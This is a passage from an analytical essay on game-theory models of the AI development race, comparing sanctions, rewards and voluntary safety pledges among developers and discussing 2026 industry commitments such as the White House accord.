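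Stronger selection makes this worse. At β = 0.1, the population with all three strategies is unsafe more than 99.9 percent of the time at either level of risk. Drift from PS to AS happens as often as before, because the two strategies earn the same payoff. A return from AU to PS becomes much less likely, because a lone punisher earns −1 while the unsafe developers around it earn about 20, and developers who follow payoffs more closely are less likely to copy it. PS therefore prevails over AU throughout the dilemma zone when those are the only two strategies, but safe work may not prevail there once developers can be safe without punishing.

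Li and colleagues list two usual remedies: reducing the payoff that punishers give up, or punishing those who fail to punish, known as second-order free-riders. People seem willing to accept the second. In an experiment described in *The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff*, most participants chose to support a common punishment fund if it also penalised second-order free-riders. The race model has no strategy that does this, but it does have one in which punishers recover the payoff they give up.

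### When the punisher overtakes

If the sanction costs the target much more speed than the punisher, the punisher can win. Suppose PS gives up 0.3 and takes 1 off its rival. After the first round PS moves at 0.7 and AU at 0.5. PS needs about 142 rounds to finish and AU would need 198, so the prize goes to PS. The payoffs at a disaster risk of 0.2 are:

| | Rival is PS | Rival is AU |
|---|---|---|
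| **PS** | 51 | 71.5 |
| **AU** | 1.7 | 61.6 |

PS is now the better choice whatever the rival does. A single punisher in an unsafe population earns more than everyone around it, so others copy it and the strategy spreads. This also largely solves the second-order free-rider problem. Punishers still drift into AS and AU still invades, but new punishers quickly take over again. With all three strategies present, the population is unsafe only about 7 percent of the time at β = 0.01 and less than 2 percent at β = 0.1.

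A risk of 0.2 lies in the innovation zone, where developers earn more if they all work unsafely. Each would earn 61.6 per round without punishers, but earns 51, or 17 percent less, once punishers have taken over. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, although no regulator is involved and it results from competitors copying whoever is doing best. The first punishers earn 71.5 by overtaking unsafe rivals, but this gain disappears as punishers become common and no unsafe rivals are left to overtake.

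In the dilemma zone, the same sanction works as intended. At a risk of 0.6, it cuts unsafe behaviour from nearly 100 percent of the time to about 3 percent and raises the average payoff from 30.8 to about 50. The problem is that a sanction this efficient works equally well at every level of risk, including zero, because a punisher who wins the race benefits from working safely even without the threat of disaster.

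Sanctions that slow both sides equally cannot over-regulate in this way, because their threshold never falls below 1 − 1/s, where the innovation zone ends. Over-regulation becomes possible once the punisher starts to win the race, which happens roughly when the target loses 0.5 more speed than the punisher, enough to cancel its original advantage. The change is abrupt. When PS gives up 0.3 of its own speed, cutting its rival's speed by 0.80 lets PS prevail above a risk of about 0.65, while cutting it by 0.81 lets PS prevail at any risk. No real sanction could be that finely adjusted. As in the basic game, the jump occurs because whoever finishes first takes the whole prize.

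The figure of 61.6 leaves out harm to outsiders, so the result may not be over-regulation once their losses are counted. If each disaster caused outsiders losses of more than about 3,500, roughly a third of the prize, society as a whole would be better off with the safe population.

Han and colleagues say that over-regulation generally does not arise in social dilemmas. In a public goods game more cooperation is always better for the group, so punishment can lose the group more than it gains but cannot enforce the wrong behaviour. Punishment can do so outside such games. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* starts from the observation that people also punish others for breaking norms that do no good, such as those on sexual purity in some cultures. A safety rule in the innovation zone would be a mild example of such a norm, if only the developers' own earnings are counted.

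People may also question the motives of a punisher who profits from punishing. In a model by Li and colleagues, egoistic punishers, who recover from free-riders some of what they lost to them, outcompete altruistic ones, but people may react less well to them. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* reports an experiment with 950 participants in which one player could split 20 dollars with another or keep it all, and in some versions a third player received a bonus for punishing. Making punishment profitable harmed cooperation. Developers in the race model consider only payoffs, so a rival's motive for slowing them down makes no difference to them. In an actual race, a company that reports a competitor and then overtakes it would have trouble persuading anyone that it acted for safety. Han and colleagues acknowledge that developers may interfere with each other for bad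 reasons, for example through cyberattacks, but in their model only safe developers interfere, and only with unsafe ones.

They advise strong sanctions where people can establish early that the risk is high, as with new aircraft, medical products and biotechnology. Where the risk is unknown, they consider rewards the safer choice. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, explore another option, sanctioning only developers who have promised to work safely.

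## Do rewards for safe rivals work better than sanctions?

A developer could speed up safe rivals instead of slowing down unsafe ones. Han and colleagues model this with a rewarding strategy called RS. A developer using RS plays SAFE in every round, and whenever its rival has just played SAFE, it gives up s_α of its own speed to add s_β to the rival's. It might do this by sharing knowledge, lending staff or offering other support. RS gives nothing to an always-unsafe developer (AU), so against AU it earns the same as an always-safe developer (AS) would.

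### How a reward changes the payoffs

Suppose a reward costs the giver 1.5 in speed and adds 3 to the receiver's. With the usual values and a disaster risk of p_r = 0.75, the average payoffs per round are:

| | Rival is AS | Rival is AU | Rival is RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AS** | B/2W + 1 = 51 | 0.6 | B(1 + s_β)/W + 1 = 401 |
| **AU** | (1 − p_r)(sB/W + 2.4) = 38.1 | (1 − p_r)(sB/2W + 2) = 19.25 | (1 − p_r)(sB/W + 2.4) = 38.1 |
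| **RS** | 1 | 0.6 | B(1 + s_β − s_α)/2W + 1 = 126 |

Two rewarders each give up 1.5 units of speed and receive 3, so both move at speed 2.5. They finish in 40 rounds instead of 100, so each one's half of the prize is worth 125 per round instead of 50.

RS is risk-dominant over AU when its payoffs against RS and AU add up to more than AU's. Leaving out market income, that means

B(1 + s_β − s_α)/2W > (1 − p_r)3sB/2W,

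which rearranges to

p_r > 1 − (1 + s_β − s_α)/(3s).

For this reward the threshold is 1 − 2.5/4.5, or about 0.44 (0.45 with market income). AS prevails over AU only above 0.78. The dilemma zone starts at 0.33, so RS prevails in much more of it than AS does.

With rewards, the threshold depends only on how much more speed the receiver gains than the giver loses. If the two amounts are equal, the reward leaves the threshold at 0.78, whereas a sanction that slows both sides equally still lowers it. A reward covers the whole dilemma zone only if the receiver's gain exceeds the giver's loss by at least 2, which is twice the normal speed of a safe developer.

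Experiments with people support the same conclusion. *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding* reports that Vyrastekova and van Soest found rewards worked only if the receiver gained more than the giver paid, and had no effect when they only transferred money between players. Sharing knowledge could meet this condition because the giver keeps it. Lending staff is less promising because an engineer helping a rival is not working on the lender's own system.

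### Why rewarders disappear

RS always loses to AS. An AS developer accepts the reward, gives nothing back and wins the race, so it earns 401 while the rewarder earns 1. AS does at least as well as RS against every possible rival. Even a tiny reward makes the giver lose the whole prize, because even a slight lead wins all of it.

The population therefore cycles from AS to unsafe developers to rewarders and back to AS. Rewarders are rarely in the majority, but Han and colleagues say they catalyse the success of AS by moving the population out of the unsafe state.

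They can do this because they earn so much from each other. At p_r = 0.75, they earn more than unsafe developers once they make up about 18 percent of the population, compared with 59 percent for AS.

In new calculations from the payoff matrix, with 100 developers and selection intensity β = 0.01, a population that can choose only AS or AU is unsafe 96 percent of the time. Adding RS cuts that to 20 percent, although everyone uses RS only about 0.2 percent of the time. For nearly all the remaining time, everyone uses AS.

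Han and colleagues also attribute part of the effect to the fast change from RS to AS. In these calculations, that change is likely even with a weak reward (s_α = s_β = 1), where a single AS developer takes over a population of rewarders with probability 0.78, compared with 0.94 for the stronger reward. The stronger reward makes a much bigger difference at the previous step, where a lone rewarder becomes about 94 times as likely to take over an unsafe population.

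The reward is less useful than the threshold of 0.44 suggests. At p_r = 0.6, RS is clearly risk-dominant over AU, yet the population is still unsafe 99.8 percent of the time. Rewarders soon give way to AS, which ends the reward, and AS cannot last at this level of risk because the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A single unsafe newcomer takes over an AS population with probability 11 percent, compared with 0.2 percent at p_r = 0.75, where the game resembles the stag hunt. The reward can therefore help move a population to safety at p_r = 0.75, but it cannot keep one safe at p_r = 0.6. Even if the reward added 10 to the receiver's speed at the same cost, the population would be unsafe about 79 percent of the time at p_r = 0.6.

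Rewarders would do better if they rewarded only other rewarders. AS would then earn 51 against them, while they would earn 126 from each other, so free-riding would no longer be an advantage. Developers would need to know who had given rewards, but the model doesn't include that information. Reputation also matters in experiments. *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding* notes that players never learned who had rewarded them in both experiments it discusses in which rewards had disappointing results, and that rewards worked better when players met repeatedly and knew each other's identity.

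### Rewards and sanctions in the three zones

In the compliance zone, where safe work spreads without help, neither rewards nor sanctions change the outcome. The only difference is that developers who always work safely (AS) take over the whole population when the other safe strategy is to reward, but share it with punishers (PS) when the other safe strategy is to sanction.

In the dilemma zone, Han and colleagues find that sanctions reduce unsafe work at least as well as rewards for most combinations of cost and effect. Rewards do better when they cost the giver a lot of speed but add much more to the receiver's. The table below gives new calculations of the share of time in which everyone works unsafely, again at p_r = 0.75 and β = 0.01:

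| Speed given up (s_α) | Speed the target gains or loses (s_β) | Unsafe with rewards | Unsafe with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 92% | 49% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 46% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 1.5 | 20% | 0.2% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 20% | 31% |

The last two rows show when rewards work better than sanctions. The reward works equally well in both, because the recipient gains 1.5 more than the rewarder gives up. The sanction works far worse in the last row. A punisher that gives up nothing stops its rival and wins the race, but one that gives up 1.5 also stops itself, and nobody gets the prize. Rewards work better in that row because a rewarder can give up just as much and keep going, as long as other rewarders reward it in return.

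Stronger selection widens the gap. At β = 0.1, the unsafe share in the last row becomes less than 0.1 percent with rewards and 96 percent with sanctions. But a lone rewarder then has only about a one-in-300-million chance of taking over an unsafe population, so the long-run average is of little use for predicting what would happen in any period a regulator cares about.

Han and colleagues find that rewards in the innovation zone never cause the over-regulation that highly efficient sanctions can. Unsafe work stays common because any rewarders who become established are replaced by players who always work safely (AS), who are then replaced by players who always work unsafely (AU).

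This weakness also limits rewards in the dilemma zone. Here it keeps developers from an outcome better than unsafe work. At p_r = 0.2, if all developers gave the 1.5-for-3 reward, each would earn 126, about twice what they earn when all work unsafely. With a reward this productive, unsafe work is not the best outcome at any level of risk. Han and colleagues count the return to unsafe work as the desired result because they compare it only with safe work at normal speed.

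### When developers can choose either incentive

Han and colleagues also put AS, AU, punishers (PS) and rewarders (RS) into one population. Punishers always play SAFE, so rewarders reward them too, and punishers replace rewarders just as AS does. The amount of unsafe work ends up close to what it would be with punishers alone. They conclude that if developers are left to organise themselves, sanctions are more likely to prevail than rewards.

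New calculations support this for a sanction and a reward that each cost 1 and have an effect of 1. At p_r = 0.75 and β = 0.01, the population is unsafe 47 percent of the time with all four strategies and 49 percent without rewarders. With a cost of 1.5 and an effect of 3, however, combining the incentives works much better than using either alone: the population is unsafe about 9 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent with rewarders only and 31 percent with punishers only. Rewarders are better at breaking into an unsafe population, and the punishers who later replace them are better at keeping unsafe developers out.

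Experiments also suggest that rewards and sanctions can complement each other. Hou, Wang and colleagues had 280 students play a public goods game in *Which is the ideal sanction for cooperation?* (2018). Cooperation rose greatly when a third party could both reward and punish. In the much larger experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, groups that could punish earned more if they could also reward, whatever the game's other features.

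People also seem more willing to reward than the model implies. Participants in the study by Alsobay and colleagues gave 29,804 rewards and 15,471 punishments, even though each coin spent on a reward gave the receiver at most 1.5 coins and each coin spent on punishment could take away up to 4. But these players had reasons to reward that an RS developer in the race lacks, such as gratitude or the hope of getting something back.

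### Are rewards safer when nobody knows the risk?

Han and colleagues recommend strong sanctions when the risk is known to be high, and rewards when the risk is unknown. They prefer rewards in the second case because an efficient sanction might suppress profitable work if the risk turns out to be low, whereas a reward would do no harm.

Rewards are safer in that sense, but a sanction can still be the better choice. Suppose a regulator thinks the risk is either 0.2 or 0.6, and can encourage developers to use either a sanction or a reward that costs 0.3 and has an effect of 1. If the risk is 0.2, the sanction lowers the average payoff by about 10 per round compared with the reward. If the risk is 0.6, the reward leaves nearly everyone unsafe, and the sanction raises the average payoff by about 20. The sanction is better unless the low risk is at least twice as likely as the high one. Counting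 the harm that disasters do to outsiders would strengthen the case for the sanction.

The regulator can also use a more cautious sanction that slows both sides equally. This sanction cannot over-regulate, and at p_r = 0.75 it suppresses much more unsafe work than a reward of the same size.

To support their advice, Han and colleagues cite Britain's history of public rewards for innovation and proposals for rewarding Covid-19 vaccines. In those cases, a government or another outside body would pay. In the model, competitors give up some of their own speed to reward a rival, and no outside body contributes. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) nevertheless describes the result as a comparison of government taxes and subsidies, and repeats the claim that only taxes can lead to over-regulation.

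That conclusion may not hold once the cost of the subsidy is counted. Suppose an outside body adds 0.6 to the speed of every safe developer, so that safe developers move at 1.6 and unsafe ones at 1.5. Safe developers then win every race against unsafe ones, and safety spreads at any level of risk. At p_r = 0.2, each developer earns 81 per round, compared with 61.6 if everyone worked unsafely. But if the subsidy costs more than about 19 per developer per round, the funder spends more than the developers gain. That would also be over-regulation, though the funder would bear the loss instead of the developers.

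### What if speed itself is dangerous?

A rewarded developer can move much faster than an unsafe one. If two developers reward each other, and each reward slows the giver by 1.5 and speeds up the recipient by 3, both move at 2.5. An AS developer with a rewarding rival moves at 4. In the model, these developers face no risk of disaster at any speed, because risk comes only from playing UNSAFE.

This is a strong assumption. If moving at speed 2.5 carried a disaster risk of more than about 28 percent, rewarders would no longer be risk-dominant over AU at p_r = 0.6. In the model, the fast period would be short because AS, which moves at speed 1, soon replaces the rewarders, but a government that kept paying the reward would keep everyone moving fast.

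In other models, speed itself is dangerous. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to develop. Once the more advanced firm passes a safety threshold that rises over time, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A reward that sped up the leading firm could increase that risk, even if the firm took every precaution it knew of.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) separates the effects of speed and safety work. Slower development gives researchers more time to learn how to make each new system safe. In the main scenario, three racing labs devote 5 percent of their computing power to safety and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Making every lab use 25 percent for safety lowers that chance to 53.6 percent, but a common limit on the share of computing power that goes to capability research lowers it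 to 4.1 percent. Gan presents these numbers as illustrations and takes the 75 percent from another group's scenario, so they are not estimates of the real risk. They show how a lab could take more precautions and still be dangerous because it moves too fast.

In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings at once, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow down to the pace they would choose together. Rewarders, by contrast, share only with safe rivals, and whoever receives the help races ahead. Whether sharing speeds up or slows down a race may therefore depend on whether it leaves any lab with a lead. Gan cautions that in practice labs release their findings late and keep some of their research private.

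### When a subsidy makes rivals less careful

Jensen and colleagues test the idea of helping safe developers more directly. In their model, developers buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. A developer with higher performance is more likely to win, and a disaster hurts everyone. The team solves the model numerically for many sets of values, so the findings are patterns in the results, not proofs.

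A large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster as unlikely as the funder wants. Its rivals can barely compete, so it can put most of its effort into safety. But a moderate subsidy can backfire. If one developer is only somewhat more concerned about safety than the others, subsidizing its computing power often lowers overall safety, because its rivals neglect safety to keep up. When making a system more powerful also makes it much harder to keep safe, no subsidy can be better than a moderate subsidy to either developer.

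Whether to subsidise the more careful developer also depends on why it is more careful. If it thinks safety is harder to achieve than its rival does, subsidising it is better when their beliefs differ greatly and only the winner can cause a disaster. If it would lose more from a disaster, subsidising the less careful rival is often better. That rival is quicker to neglect safety under pressure, so a lead makes it safer, while the careful developer gives up less safety when it falls behind.

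A reward that pushes one safe developer ahead could tempt the others to stop being safe. Han and colleagues' model cannot produce this effect, because an AS developer stays safe even when it falls behind, and an AU developer is already as unsafe as it can be. However, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who were behind were more likely to choose UNSAFE.

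### What cooperation experiments add

Experiments have not settled which incentive works better in general. *Long-lasting effects of incentives and social preference* cites a meta-analysis that found no statistically significant difference between rewards and punishments in repeated games. Pedrazzini, Gurtner and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, describe an experiment in which a sanctioning system raised both cooperation and earnings, and nearly all players eventually chose to join it.

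The answer may depend on how long the incentive lasts. In *Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate*, Lefebvre and Stenger (2020) introduced incentives into a public goods game and then withdrew them. Monetary sanctions produced the highest contributions, but the effect of rewards was much more persistent after the incentives ended. That would be a reason to prefer rewards for a temporary scheme. But developers in the race model respond only to current payoffs, so they have no gratitude or habit to keep them behaving safely once a reward stops.

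None of these experiments tests the claim that rewards are better when the risk is unknown, because over-regulation can't occur in a standard public goods game. A proper test would need a game in which players sometimes do better by taking the risk, and whoever sets the incentive doesn't know when.

Whether players can opt out may also affect which incentive works better. Bravo and Squazzoni (2013), in *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas*, found that punishment raised cooperation more than rewards when each was used alone, but that rewards had the stronger effect when players could choose whether to take part. Developers in the race model cannot opt out, and any of them can be sanctioned without having agreed to the rules.

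## Can voluntary commitments prevent over-regulation?

A sanction that takes little to impose raises developers' earnings in the dilemma zone but lowers them in the innovation zone. A regulator would have to know which zone a race is in to apply the sanction only where it helps, and early in a technology's life it probably can't tell. In *Voluntary safety commitments*, Han and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by letting developers choose whether the sanction applies to them.

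### How the pledge works

Before the race, each developer decides whether to sign a pledge to play SAFE in every round. The pledge binds only if both sign; otherwise, either can play UNSAFE without punishment. A developer that breaks a binding pledge loses s_β of its speed, as in the earlier model of sanctions.

Either the rival that kept its promise or an institution outside the race, such as the European Union or the United Nations, can impose the sanction. A rival that does so gives up s_α of its own speed. Signing also lowers a developer's payoff by ε each round, because signers give up other options. Han and colleagues don't say what value they gave ε.

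The model has five strategies:

| Strategy | Signs? | If both sign | If there is no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AS-in** | Yes | SAFE | UNSAFE |
| **PS** | Yes | SAFE, and punishes a rival that plays UNSAFE | UNSAFE |
| **AU-in** | Yes | UNSAFE | UNSAFE |
| **AS-out** | No | – | SAFE |
| **AU-out** | No | – | UNSAFE |

AS-in is the second-order free-rider because it keeps its promise but leaves punishment to others. AU-in signs to exploit developers that are safe only under an agreement. AU-out is unsafe but does not promise otherwise. When an institution enforces the agreement, the model omits PS and keeps the other four strategies.

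In the earlier model, PS worked safely whatever its rival did. In this one, it works unsafely against any rival that refuses to sign, as does AS-in. The results depend heavily on this change.

### Why a refusal carries information

Take the usual values and a disaster risk of p_r = 0.6. Without pledges, an always-safe developer finds out too late that its rival is unsafe, and averages 0.6 per round to the rival's 60.96. A developer that asks for a pledge learns the same thing before the race starts. If the rival refuses, it drops its own precautions and neither gets ahead. Leaving out the cost of signing, the payoffs per round are:

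| | Rival is an honest signer (AS-in or PS) | Rival is AU-out |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest signer** | 51 | 30.8 |
| **AU-out** | 30.8 | 30.8 |

When the signer knows that the other player has refused to sign, its payoff rises by about 30 per round. The non-signer's payoff falls by about as much, because it no longer has a slow rival to beat.

An honest signer and a non-signer earn the same when they meet. They differ only in what they earn against their own kind, so honest signers prevail over AU-out when

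B/2W + b/2 − c > (1 − p_r)(sB/2W + b/2),

which with these values means p_r > 0.34. This is also the condition for an all-safe population to earn more than an all-unsafe one. Above that risk, developers that copy whoever earns most will copy the signers. Below it they will copy the non-signers. Nobody has to measure the risk, provided that it shows up in the payoffs developers see. A signing cost of 1 per round raises the threshold only slightly, by between 0.01 and 0.03, depending on whether signers also pay when the rival refuses.

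The pledge also makes it easier for a population to leave an unsafe state. At p_r = 0.75, a lone always-safe developer has almost no chance of taking over an unsafe population, because it loses every race. A lone signer among AU-out developers is at no disadvantage, because it works just as they do until it meets another signer. With 100 developers and selection intensity β = 0.1, it has about a 12 percent chance of taking over.

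The agreement depends on signers threatening to work unsafely if the other developer refuses to sign. If they stayed safe, a developer that is unsafe and won't sign (AU-out) would win every race against them, and the threshold would return to 0.775. The same threat applies to a developer that is safe but won't sign (AS-out).

### Results in the three zones

Han and colleagues compare a punishment that slows the punisher by 0.3 and its target by 1 with one that slows both by 1. With either punishment, they find that AU-out dominates when the risk is low, PS in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and AS-out at higher risks. Developers are therefore mostly unsafe in the innovation zone and mostly safe elsewhere, which gives them the highest payoff. They report that this pattern also holds when the strength of selection, β, is 0.1 or 10 instead of their main value of 1.

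The table gives new calculations from their payoffs, with 100 developers, β = 0.1 and no cost of signing. It shows how much of the time everyone works unsafely:

| Disaster risk | Punishment | Without pledges (AS, AU, PS) | With pledges (five strategies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (innovation zone) | cheap | under 2% | 98% |
| 0.2 | costly | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.6 (dilemma zone) | cheap | 1% | 1% |
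| 0.6 | costly | nearly 100% | 67% |
| 0.75 (dilemma zone) | cheap | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.75 | costly | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 0.9 (compliance zone) | either | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

In the first row, voluntary commitments prevent over-regulation because developers can refuse to sign. They do refuse, and nobody punishes them. Han and colleagues interpret their earlier model of sanctions as one in which every developer has in effect signed without being asked.

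With costly punishment, pledges help in the dilemma zone instead. At 0.75, they turn an almost entirely unsafe population into a safe one, but at 0.6 the population is still unsafe two thirds of the time.

Two of the reported results don't follow from the payoffs. Han and colleagues find AS-out dominant at high risk, but at p_r = 0.9 honest signers are risk-dominant over AS-out unless signing costs at least 7 per round. They also find that safe work dominates at p_r = 0.75 even without pledges, but it doesn't when punishment is costly. This may be because, at β = 1, some of the takeovers that decide these cases have probabilities below 1 in 10^100, which standard numerical methods can't handle reliably. The disagreement about AS-out hardly matters for policy, since AS-out and honest signers both work safely among themselves.

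### Developers that sign and cheat

Nearly all the unsafe work that remains at p_r = 0.6 comes from cheats (AU-in). When punishing greatly reduces the punisher's own payoff, a lone punisher earns far less than the cheats around it, so nobody copies it. Cheating disappears only if the population first drifts from AU-in to AU-out, which earns the same. Honest signers can then take over. Han and colleagues also find cheats when punishment is inefficient, and suggest damaging a cheat's public reputation as a stronger sanction.

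The unsafe share at p_r = 0.6 also falls, from 67 percent to about a quarter, if signing lowers a developer's payoff by 1 per round. Cheats surrounded by other cheats gain nothing in return, so they soon stop signing, and honest signers can replace them. A pledge that imposes a modest burden, such as admitting auditors, is therefore better than one that imposes none.

An outside institution gets rid of the cheats more directly. If it takes 1 off a cheat's speed without slowing the honest side, the cheat moves at 0.5 and loses to a safe rival moving at 1. Cheating is then a losing strategy at any level of risk, so developers choose between signing honestly and refusing openly. If the institution sanctioned all unsafe developers, whether or not they had signed, safety would spread even at zero risk. Han and colleagues find that reducing this universal sanction to 0.5 causes less over-regulation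 but also does less for safety in the dilemma zone. They leave out what the institution spends on monitoring.

### What the remedy needs

In the model, the enforcer sees every violation. Real precautions are harder to observe, but the enforcer may not need to catch every cheat. Suppose an institution's sanction makes a cheat lose the race. At p_r = 0.6, a lone cheat among honest signers gains only if its chance of being caught is below about one in six. At p_r = 0.4, where safety matters less and cheating brings a larger gain, that threshold rises to about 45 percent. The institution also has to catch the cheat early, because slowing it down after it has won has no effect.

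Han and colleagues say that sanctions are essential for good outcomes. The payoffs support this at p_r = 0.6, where a free pledge without sanctions leaves the population unsafe about 99 percent of the time. But at p_r = 0.75, the same pledge produces safe work almost all the time. The race then resembles a stag hunt, so signers have no reason to cheat each other and only need the pledge to identify one another. An unenforceable pledge may therefore do some good when developers believe disaster is likely enough to make cheating unprofitable.

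Letting developers refuse the pledge is harder to defend when a disaster would harm people outside the race, who don't sign the pledge and have no say in whether a developer refuses it. The behaviour that spreads is also the best one only when counting just the developers' own payoffs.

The agreement also covers just two developers. In a larger race, any developer could veto a pledge that requires everyone to agree, and a pledge among only some developers would leave the signers exposed to competition from the rest. Han and colleagues expect the same qualitative results with more players but leave group pledges for future work. They cite experiments in which commitments promoted cooperation, but everyone in those games knew which behaviour was best for the group, so the experiments don't test whether a pledge can avoid over-regulation.

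### The pledges of 2026

Han and colleagues distinguish their proposal from soft law, meaning guidelines and codes of conduct that governments don't directly enforce. The best-known pledges of 2026 are closer to soft law.

In February, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it promises to have in place for more capable models. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The original pledge resembled an always-safe strategy. The revised policy is conditional, like a signer's conduct in the model, but the condition is who is ahead rather than whether rivals have promised to be safe. Rivals did not have to sign anything in return and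 could not punish a breach.

Anthropic also controls the wording of its current goals. Its archive, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), lists goals that the company has completed or "meaningfully modified". One goal, from February, was to find ways around its own safeguards as effectively as the outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic reports meeting this goal almost three months early. A company can keep promises like this, and publishing them lets outsiders see when they change. In the model, however, a developer that breaks its pledge can't avoid the sanction by rewriting the pledge.

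The White House Accord on Super Intelligence comes closer to a mutual agreement. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. It describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. According to the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the accord is not legally binding, sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise it.

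Violations would also be hard to identify. The accord does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls", as the governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky pointed out in Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the government has appointed no common auditor and that there is no single method of testing. The accord also contains no commitment to slow down, so a company could honour all of it and still race.

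In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin judges the accord by a test from his work helping to run the US committee that screens foreign investment. The test requires an agreement to be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. He objects that the accord mostly says what companies "should" do and leaves their commercial incentives unchanged. In the model, too, signing changes behaviour only if it changes payoffs. Because all six companies signed, their signatures don't distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

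Companies that break the accord may face an indirect sanction from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against deceptive business practices. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argued in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026) that breaking a public commitment could count as deceptive. The accord supports this argument because it ends with a statement that the companies "are committed to doing this", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). But the FTC would still have to show what the companies had promised, which is difficult because the accord does not define its main terms.

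Han and colleagues would rely on legal contracts instead. But competitors that agree to slow down together may violate antitrust law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked the government to waive antitrust restrictions for work on safety. Martin thinks it is unclear whether Trump's signature amounts to agreement.

Mehta gave companies another reason to keep their word: people will use AI more if they trust the company behind it. Amodei (2026) similarly argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when recruits choose a company for its safety practices, its competitors start to copy those practices. The race model has no customers or employees who care about safety, so it may understate the value of a good reputation. At p_r = 0.6, though, that reputation would have to be worth just over 20 per round, as much as the charge, to make safe work risk-dominant.

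The accord became somewhat easier to check in December. After a meeting at the White House, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Outsiders can see whether a company has missed a deadline, but that doesn't tell them whether the controls work. The statement that Reuters summarised mentions no penalty for missing a deadline.

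Anthropic has gone further on its own. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks and will wait 14 days before using newly trained AI to research future models. These steps slow the company down whether or not its rivals do the same. An always-safe developer in the game model accepts the same disadvantage, which is usually why that strategy fails.

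Amodei now wants legislation, including mandatory testing and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. A law would also bind developers that never signed a pledge. In the model, such a law is an unconditional sanction. Legislators would therefore need to estimate the risk, which the pledge was meant to make unnecessary, or judge that the possible harm to outsiders justifies the law regardless of the level of risk.

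## What if regulators also respond to incentives?

The outside institutions in the models so far have no interests of their own and impose every sanction the modeller specifies. Real regulators have budgets, and private auditors have to make a profit, so either may prefer to spend less on inspections. Other models therefore treat regulators as a separate population alongside developers. Members of each population copy its highest earners, and the best choice for each group depends on what the other is doing.

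### Private regulators in the AI race

In a regulatory market, a government sets safety targets and AI firms must hire private regulators to show that they meet the targets. Clark and Hadfield proposed this for AI in 2019, and supporters hope that regulators would compete to find better ways of detecting unsafe work. Bova, Di Stefano and Han add such a market to a model of the AI race in *Both Eyes Open* (2023) and ask how the government should pay the regulators.

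Each regulator chooses to be high-quality or low-quality. A high-quality regulator has better tools and staff, which lower its profit by 1 for each firm it regulates. It catches an unsafe firm with probability 0.6 and then slows the firm to half the speed of a safe one, leaving it a one-in-three chance of winning. A low-quality regulator never catches unsafe firms.

Firms see how good their regulator is before they decide how to work. They can be always safe, always unsafe, or conditional, which means safe only under a high-quality regulator. With a disaster risk of p_r = 0.6 and the usual speed and prize, but without market income, their payoffs per round are:

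| | Low-quality regulator, safe rival | Low-quality regulator, unsafe rival | High-quality regulator, safe rival | High-quality regulator, unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe firm** | 49 | −1 | 49 | 39 |
| **Unsafe firm** | 60 | 30 | 44 | 25.2 |

Firms face a prisoner's dilemma under a low-quality regulator, but safe work always has the higher payoff under a high-quality one. A conditional firm works safely only under a high-quality regulator, so it makes the better choice for itself in both cases.

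### Paying for catches or paying for vigilance

The government can't see a regulator's quality directly. If it paid every regulator the same amount, low-quality regulators would still earn more than high-quality ones, so it has to link the payment to something it can see.

A **bounty incentive** pays the regulator an amount g for catching unsafe firms and nothing otherwise. A **vigilant incentive** pays g whether or not there is anything to catch, but the government takes the money back if the regulator misses a violation. The table shows how much a regulator gains by being high-quality instead of low-quality:

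| Firms are | Bounty | Vigilant | Bounty, g = 2 | Vigilant, g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always unsafe | 0.6g − 1 | 0.36g − 1 | 0.2 | −0.28 |
| conditional | −1 | g − 1 | −1 | 1 |
| always safe | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

(The 0.36 is 0.6 squared, because a regulator keeps the vigilant payment only if it catches both competing firms.)

Suppose the bounty is 2 and all firms are unsafe. Regulators gain 0.2 by investing in quality, so more of them invest. Firms then learn to be safe when they face a high-quality regulator. This leaves regulators with no one to catch, so investing loses them 1 and they stop. Firms that are safe only under high-quality regulators then go back to unsafe work. A regulator that invested again would gain nothing, because its firms would become safe at once and the bounty is paid only for catching unsafe firms.

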